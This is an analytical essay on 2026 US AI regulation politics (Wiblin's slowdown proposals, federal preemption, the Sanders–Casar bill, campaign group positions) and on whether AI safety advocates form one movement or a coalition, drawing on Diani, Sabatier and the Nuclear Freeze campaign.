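Wiblin therefore proposes ways to make progress despite the veto. Congress could begin with measures popular in both parties, such as whistleblower protections, incident reports to Congress and stronger controls on chip exports to China. It could also require companies to secure their models against theft before training more powerful ones, which would be a narrow conditional pause.

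A second opportunity is legislation the government must pass, such as the annual defence bill, which a president is reluctant to veto. Wiblin would use it to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests frontier models. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about $15 million a year and says Britain spends roughly 50 times as much relative to the size of its economy. That is plausible. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding. The American economy is roughly eight times as large as Britain's, so the adjusted ratio is about 48. More money would not require the companies or the rest of the government to listen to CAISI.

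Senators could also question Trump's nominees about AI and reject some of them. Finally, committees could make company staff answer under oath about which models they are training, how much computing power they use and whether they have left embarrassing safety tests unpublished. These hearings may be the most useful part of the plan in the short run, because they need neither 60 votes nor the president's signature.

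Wiblin does not think any of this would be enough. He wants to slow the race while AI is around human level, so that companies have time to test their models and check their work. He expects Congress to agree only after another shock at least as alarming as the attack on Hugging Face, and wants people to draft laws before it happens. He guesses that the slogan will then be "ban superintelligence", and he intends his proposals to give officials a practical way to carry out such a ban.

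One proposal would require each company to use a minimum share of its computing power to serve customers. If a company had 100 units and used 60 for research, a rule reserving 70% for customers would cut research to 30 units. A regulator could adjust the pace by changing the percentage. But if the company's computing power doubled, the same rule would allow 60 units of research again, and the regulator would have to raise the customers' share to 85% to hold research at 30. Officials would also have to define "customer", since a company might otherwise sell computing to its own research subsidiary.

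Another rule would make companies wait at least six months after training a model before using it internally. This is aimed at AI that helps build its successor. If a company produced a new model every four months, it could not use the latest one to help build the next. Wiblin would also put government auditors inside the companies, let the companies quickly challenge political decisions in court, and ban models that can do too much without writing their reasoning down.

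The plan is a significant change from 2023, when Holden Karnofsky wanted a pause but would not campaign for one. Now an organisation that effective altruists founded is publicly asking Congress for a slowdown. The organisation does not speak for the whole movement, and in 2025 its co-founder William MacAskill still leaned slightly against a slowdown.

### The fight over preemption

The two election networks disagreed most directly about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* calls it a key point of contention between them. For example, Congress might give companies 15 days to report a serious incident while New York gives them 72 hours. Companies could take the full 15 days if the federal rule preempted New York's law, but would still have to meet the state deadline if the federal rule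 were only a minimum.

Supporters of preemption say that companies release the same model everywhere and should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. OpenAI wants only the federal government to regulate AI, while Anthropic has supported stricter state laws, according to the Los Angeles Times. The case for one national standard is reasonable if the standard is good. But Congress has never passed a law on frontier models, so preemption without new federal duties would remove the existing state rules.

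Cruz was behind the ban on state AI laws that the Senate removed from the 2025 budget bill. Republicans then considered adding a similar limit to the annual defence bill, as the AI Now Institute's *Fight Against Attempts to Block States from Regulating AI* recounts. Trump supported the idea, but it divided his party. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports wide opposition from state attorneys general and prominent figures in his movement. Trump later signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to sue states over "onerous" AI laws. The order is weaker than a statute because a later president can revoke it and courts can reject the lawsuits.

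In March 2026 the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress to preempt state AI laws. Build American AI, the non-profit arm of Leading the Future, urged Congress to adopt the framework, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. The November result probably ended any chance of a standalone preemption bill, but Democrats could still accept some preemption in exchange for Republican votes or Trump's signature.

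The state laws are more valuable to people who want regulation because Trump can veto a bill passed by Congress but not one passed by California's legislature. Wiblin would leave those laws in place and wants California to do more as a stopgap. People who agree on this still disagree about other parts of a federal bill. Earlier in November, Wiblin had accused Anthropic of promoting a federal bill that would make it harder to stop dangerous training.

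### What Congress is being asked to do

Democrats and some Republicans had proposed a wide range of measures by December. Representative Lori Trahan wants independent experts to test leading models. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) cites Reuters reporting that the senators negotiating with Klobuchar want the government to be able to block the release of unsafe models, subject to appeal in federal court.

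A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet department for AI. It would also pause the training of systems that use more than 10²⁵ operations until the department had a process for reviewing them. That threshold is ten times the limit in the treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a tenth of the one in California's SB 53. Violators of the bill could face 20 years in prison.

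David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, predicts that a department with power over releases would demand changes to suppress "disinformation" and produce "a surveillance and censorship state". A licensing office could abuse its power in this way, so there is good reason to allow the court appeals that Wiblin and the Senate negotiators want. But rejecting a new law would not keep the government out of such decisions. In June, Trump's Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic says it had about 90 minutes' notice. It could not check its users' citizenship, so it shut off access for everyone.

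The table compares these demands with those of the main campaigners and Anthropic, including positions they took before the election. A dash means no specific position is established.

| Body | Audits | Incident reports | Export controls | Preemption | Slowdown | Pause | Ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours (Wiblin's plan) | Government auditors inside companies | Yes, to Congress | Strengthen them | Against | Yes | Only until models are secure against theft | Yes, through limits a regulator can adjust |
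| Public First | – | – | – | Against the industry's version | – | – | – |
| PauseAI US | – | – | – | Against | Wants a full pause | Yes, by treaty | – |
| MIRI | International inspections | – | Against countries outside its treaty | – | Wants a halt | Yes, above 10²⁴ operations | Yes, until alignment methods are reliable |
| Future of Life Institute | – | Supported SB 53, which requires them | – | – | – | Six months, in 2023 | Yes, until there is scientific consensus and public support |
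| Anthropic | Yes | Supported SB 53 | Yes | Wants federal rules as a minimum | Yes, if coordinated | No, unless AI cannot be built safely | – |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Federal review of models | – | Yes | – | Wants a pause | Yes, until a regulator sets rules | Yes, permanently |

Public First's row is the emptiest because its stated aims are general: transparency, monitoring of risks and protection of the public. Vague aims are useful to a group that has to support candidates in both parties, but they also make it hard to say what a politician who accepts its help has agreed to.

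People can make the same demand for different reasons. Wiblin wants export controls partly because they would strengthen America's position in negotiating a treaty with China, while MIRI would use them to punish countries that refused to join one. Many Republicans want them simply to keep America ahead. All three could support the same restriction on chips in 2027 and then disagree about what to do with the American lead it protects.

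The Sanders and Casar bill has no comparable overlap with Republicans' aims. Even if every Democrat supported it, it would need the votes of 11 Republican senators to survive a veto. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* reports that it was not yet clear whether moderate Democrats would support the bill.

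## The case for one movement and the case for several

Whether people who make the same demand for different reasons are one movement depends partly on the definition of "movement". Social scientists have argued over that definition for decades, because writers have applied the word to revolutions, religious sects and single-issue campaigns.

### Movements, coalitions and radical flanks

*The concept of social movement* (Diani, 1992) compares the leading definitions and combines what they have in common. It defines a social movement as an informal network of people, groups or organisations that are engaged in a political or cultural conflict and share a collective identity. Members have to regard themselves as part of the movement, and other people have to see them that way too, so an opponent's claim that they belong is not enough.

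Diani's definition is otherwise broad. Members can quarrel and form factions, and they need not protest. A church, a bureaucratic lobby group or occasionally even a political party can be part of a movement. But he distinguishes a movement from a coalition, whose partners cooperate because each expects to gain from it. The partners need no common identity and may stop cooperating when the dispute ends.

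Under an older definition, which Diani quotes from the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald, a movement is a set of opinions in favour of social change. By that definition, all the Americans who want AI development slowed are in one movement, but it would be far too large and varied for effective altruists to control.

The political scientist Paul Sabatier's concept of an advocacy coalition fits organised lobbying better. The textbook chapter *Advocacy Coalitions* quotes his 1988 definition, which covers officials, researchers and interest-group leaders who share values, causal assumptions and a view of the problem, and who show "a nontrivial degree of coordinated activity" over time. They don't need a common identity.

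In a chapter of *Theories of the Policy Process* (2007), Sabatier and Christopher Weible sort beliefs into three levels. Deep core beliefs are general values, such as the priority of liberty over equality. Policy core beliefs concern a field of policy, including how serious its main problem is, what causes it and how far the government should intervene. Secondary beliefs concern details such as budgets and programme rules. Coalitions form around policy core beliefs. In California, for example, sport and commercial fishers both opposed marine reserves but disagreed about what was causing the problem, so they formed two subcoalitions. Coordination can be as weak as watching what an ally does and choosing a strategy that complements it.

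Holly Elmore had radical flank effects in mind when she defended protests in 2023. Herbert Haines's *Radical Flank Effects* describes these as interactions among radicals, moderates and outsiders. Whether a group counts as radical depends on what a particular audience considers legitimate. According to Morgan's *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (1990), Haines studied the civil rights movement by examining how much money moderate groups received from foundations, churches, unions, companies and other outside sources. Chenoweth and Schock (2017) report that he and other scholars concluded Black Power militancy and urban riots had increased support and funding for moderates.

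Radicals can also damage moderates if outsiders fail to distinguish between them. Neither effect requires the groups to coordinate. If a senator accepts audits because PauseAI's proposed treaty frightens him, PauseAI has helped the supporters of audits, even if the two groups have never spoken.

### The Nuclear Freeze

In December 1979 the defence researcher Randall Forsberg told American peace groups that most of the public would support their proposed moratorium on nuclear weapons if it also bound the Soviet Union. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes how Forsberg then drafted a call for both countries to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. It reports that nearly a million people joined a rally in New York in June 1982, and that polls the next year found average support of 72%. The Roman Catholic Church and 25 national unions endorsed the freeze, although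 the labour movement had been rather hawkish during the Cold War.

Many arms-control experts joined the nuclear freeze campaign after it had become popular. The Federation of American Scientists, founded by atomic scientists in 1945, endorsed a freeze "in principle" in January 1982. That April, the federation's *Reagan Administration Confronts the Freeze and a Rising Popular Consciousness* (1982) listed experts who supported a Senate freeze resolution, including the physicist Hans Bethe and the former CIA director William Colby. It said arms controllers would now "have to scramble to catch up" with the public.

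Campaigners for a nuclear freeze wanted to "stop everything", but the federation's experts interpreted the demand as a "negotiator's pause" of about five years. Each side could replace some old weapons one for one, and both would then reduce their arsenals by an agreed percentage every year. Roger Molander, who ran a group called Ground Zero, worried that the campaign encouraged people to think a simple technical fix could prevent nuclear war. The federation replied that the freeze was a class of complicated proposals that would need careful negotiation.

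The experts and the peace groups fit Sabatier's definition of a coalition quite well. They agreed that the arms race was dangerous and that a verifiable treaty could stop it, and they worked together. One of the federation's staff addressed the campaign's national conference, and Forsberg was on the list of experts. The fit is weaker on duration, because Sabatier studies coalitions over a decade or more and the mass campaign had faded by the late 1980s.

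The experts and the marchers were not clearly one movement, because the experts had their own professional identity and methods. *The emergence of cooperation* (2009) calls American arms-control specialists an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share causal theories and a policy goal. Some of them also had their own contacts in Moscow. In July 1986, with the permission of both governments, American and Soviet seismologists began setting up monitoring stations around a Soviet nuclear test site to show that outsiders could verify a test ban (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, 2026).

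Antinuclear campaigns often combined people with incompatible aims. Meyer notes in *How to Save the World* that some opponents of missile defences wanted to preserve nuclear deterrence, while others hoped to end the arms race. Both groups could celebrate the treaty that restricted those defences.

President Ronald Reagan claimed that "foreign agents" had helped to instigate the nuclear freeze campaign, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it. The campaign shows that a large alliance can arise without a hidden organiser, though the comparison with the Trump administration's argument about effective altruism is imperfect because effective altruist donors did fund many AI safety groups.

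### The case for one current

The argument that the AI campaigns are one movement is that they share origins, funders, career paths and a belief in catastrophic risk.

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the most ambitious argument about origins. Their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL bundle* groups together transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are older or more obscure philosophies about transforming humanity through technology. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies are rooted in twentieth-century eugenics and now motivate the race to build artificial general intelligence, a system meant to match or exceed people at nearly any mental task. They think nobody can properly test such a system for safety because it has no defined purpose, and they want researchers to build tools for specific tasks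 instead.

Their paper helps to explain why people who fear superintelligence and people who want to build it so often share a vocabulary. But the bundle includes both groups, so the paper is a poor argument for the existence of a single campaign against AI. Torres has also placed accelerationists, who want AI as soon as possible, in the same tradition. The claim about eugenics is even weaker evidence of present aims. Several founders of modern statistics were eugenicists, but that is not a reason to infer anything about a statistician's politics today.

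The organisations that specialise in catastrophic risk do largely share funders. But a shared funder is weak evidence of a common plan, since Jaan Tallinn has helped fund both Anthropic and protesters against it.

Charts of such ties can also mislead. A later version of Diani's definition, which he wrote with Donatella Della Porta and which Commons Library's *What is a social movement* reproduces, requires "dense informal networks". Density is the share of possible ties that exist:

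density = ties ÷ (n × (n − 1) ÷ 2)

Twenty organisations can form 190 pairs. A chart with 38 lines connects only 20% of those pairs, even though it looks crowded. The lines may also represent very different things, such as a grant, a marriage or a job that ended ten years ago.

The best evidence for a single movement concerns careers. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that communities interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into an epistemic community. They studied its forums and careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Someone can discover AI safety on a forum, get advice from 80,000 Hours, win a prize and then join a company or think tank, where they cite people who took the same route. This explains how an outlook can spread without anyone giving orders. The explanation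 applies much better to safety researchers and policy staff than to unions or churches. People who share an outlook can also want different laws, as the arms-control experts did.

Most of these people share a belief in catastrophic risk from AI. In Sabatier's terms, this is a policy core belief because it concerns how serious the problem is. But they disagree about the role of government, which is also part of the policy core. William MacAskill favours many partial remedies, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks only a halt would work.

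The Economist's editorial in the Hindustan Times treats effective altruism as a single big idea with a common method. Its adherents approach ethics as an optimisation problem, whether they are thinking about charity, shrimp or AI. This is a reasonable account of an intellectual movement, and it describes MacAskill and Holden Karnofsky well. But it does not describe most people who campaign against AI, such as a resident who opposes a data centre because her electricity bill has risen.

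### The case for several movements

People with different demands can still belong to one movement. Someone who wants audits and someone who wants only disclosure can help each other for years. Elmore's and Dario Amodei's demands conflict more seriously, because he calls a pause undesirable and she wants his company to stop. If Congress let Anthropic continue at a slower pace under official supervision, Amodei would have much of what he asked for, while Elmore would still campaign to stop the company.

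The two sides also disagree about working for AI companies. 80,000 Hours has advertised safety jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI. Elmore thinks people who take such jobs are part of the problem, and expects technical safety research to be useful only after a pause. Under Della Porta and Diani's definition, a movement has clearly identified opponents, and Elmore's include Anthropic, where Karnofsky works. It is hard to say that she and Karnofsky are on the same side of this conflict, even if they share acquaintances and a fear of extinction.

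Public quarrels are weaker evidence of separate movements, because Diani expects a movement to have factions. Rob Bensinger of MIRI and MacAskill argued fiercely about a ban, but both saw themselves as disagreeing over how to prevent the same disaster, as members of one movement might. Elmore's break is stronger evidence of separation because she stopped identifying as an effective altruist.

Populists often reject the outlook that Gebru and Torres attribute to the AI safety world. Senator Josh Hawley, who wants strict rules for AI companies, told a conservative conference in 2025 that Americanism and the "transhumanist revolution" could not coexist. Steve Bannon is just as hostile to transhumanism. If effective altruism belongs in the same bundle as transhumanism, both men oppose it, even when they ask for some of the same laws as effective altruists.

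On balance, the evidence points to an advocacy coalition for frontier regulation, in which effective altruist donors and staff are central, and a smaller, overlapping pause movement. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both of California's main frontier bills, so their cooperation has outlasted a single vote. Unions and parents' groups have joined them on particular bills. Two years of cooperation is still short by Sabatier's standards, and some of these partners may leave.

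Researchers could test this description directly by asking AI groups which organisations they try to coordinate with. Weible asked participants in the dispute over marine reserves the same question and found that their answers clustered around shared policy beliefs. Researchers would learn more from such a survey than from another map of the AI groups' donors.

### Three hard examples

The table applies the definitions to people and groups that critics could easily misclassify.

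| Example | Reason to include them | Reason to exclude them | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI US | Fears extinction; receives money from Tallinn's network | Rejects the label; campaigns against companies where effective altruists work | A separate movement that sometimes joins the coalition |
| William MacAskill | Co-founded effective altruism; worries about an AI takeover | Opposes a ban and leans slightly towards faster development for now | An effective altruist who supports some regulation but no halt |
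| Steve Bannon | Signed the 2025 call to ban superintelligence | Has no known effective altruist funding, career or identity | An ally on one demand |

PauseAI US is the hardest group to place, because its funding is a reason to include it in the movement but its leader says it does not belong. Diani's definition favours the leader's answer, because outsiders cannot give a group an identity that its members reject. Under Sabatier's, the answer depends on the issue. The group's volunteers lobbied against the ban on state AI laws, as many supporters of regulation did, so it was at least a loose partner on that issue, but it is an opponent on Amodei's slowdown.

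The position of MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, shows that membership does not determine what someone wants from the government. He supports monitoring computing power, which places him close to the coalition for frontier regulation. Defining effective altruism as a campaign to halt AI would exclude him.

Bannon, whose objections to AI are partly religious, signed the same statement as scientists whose research Open Philanthropy funded. Signing one statement together is not sustained coordination, so he and the scientists belong to the same movement only if a shared opinion is enough to make one. If he and the Future of Life Institute agreed on AI policy and drafted bills together for several years, they would become an advocacy coalition, even if he considered effective altruism absurd.

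### What the classification changes in practice

For journalists, the main practical issue is whether their sources are independent. A reporter who quotes METR, Redwood Research and 80,000 Hours should tell readers about their shared donors and overlapping careers, but should not infer from those ties that Encode secretly wants PauseAI's treaty. Naming the particular grant or former employer is more accurate than calling a group "effective altruist-linked", which could mean many things.

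Journalists should also be careful with what each side says about the other. Sabatier calls the tendency of people in a policy conflict to see their opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they probably are the "devil shift". David Sacks's account of a billion-dollar propaganda machine fits this pattern, as does Elmore's belief that Open Philanthropy refused to explore a pause because it served Anthropic. Either claim could still be true, but the pattern is a reason to ask for documents.

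Legislators have a similar problem when they choose witnesses. If n experts are equally reliable and the correlation between their errors is r, their average opinion is worth about as much as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent opinions. With four witnesses and an invented correlation of 0.5, the result is 1.6. Inviting a fifth witness from the same circle raises it only to about 1.7, so someone with a different training and different funders would add more. This applies equally to four witnesses from AI companies.

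Whether these groups are one movement or a coalition also affects bargaining. If they were one movement with a leader, a senator could negotiate a compromise and expect the members to accept it. In a coalition, each concession wins over different people. Yearly audits might satisfy Anthropic and some supporters of state laws, but they would give PauseAI no reason to stop campaigning and would not help a lorry driver worried about automation.

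Funders have to decide how far they are responsible for groups they do not support. If the public sees a single movement, a blockade by StopAI may hurt Coefficient Giving's grantees. A funder could adapt Haines's method by checking whether moderate groups receive more or less outside money after a radical protest. But safety spending was already growing quickly in 2026, so the protest might not be the cause of a later rise.

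Campaigners gain from accepting partners who do not share their identity. The organisers of the nuclear freeze campaign put their headquarters in St. Louis rather than accept offices from East Coast peace groups, because they wanted to appeal to the mainstream. PauseAI can likewise work with churches and unions, as long as it does not require them to rank extinction above every other concern.

A broad alliance needs a simple slogan, which opponents can also adopt. In 1982 Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner introduced a rival resolution that also called for a "freeze", but only after both sides had reduced their forces to equal levels. Its sponsors thought the Soviet Union was ahead, so this meant larger Soviet cuts first. The Federation of American Scientists warned its members that the administration was trying to co-opt the word. "Pause" and "pace" are at least as easy to adopt. A company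 could delay a release by a fortnight and say it was pacing itself, but it could not claim to comply with MIRI's treaty while training a model above the limit.
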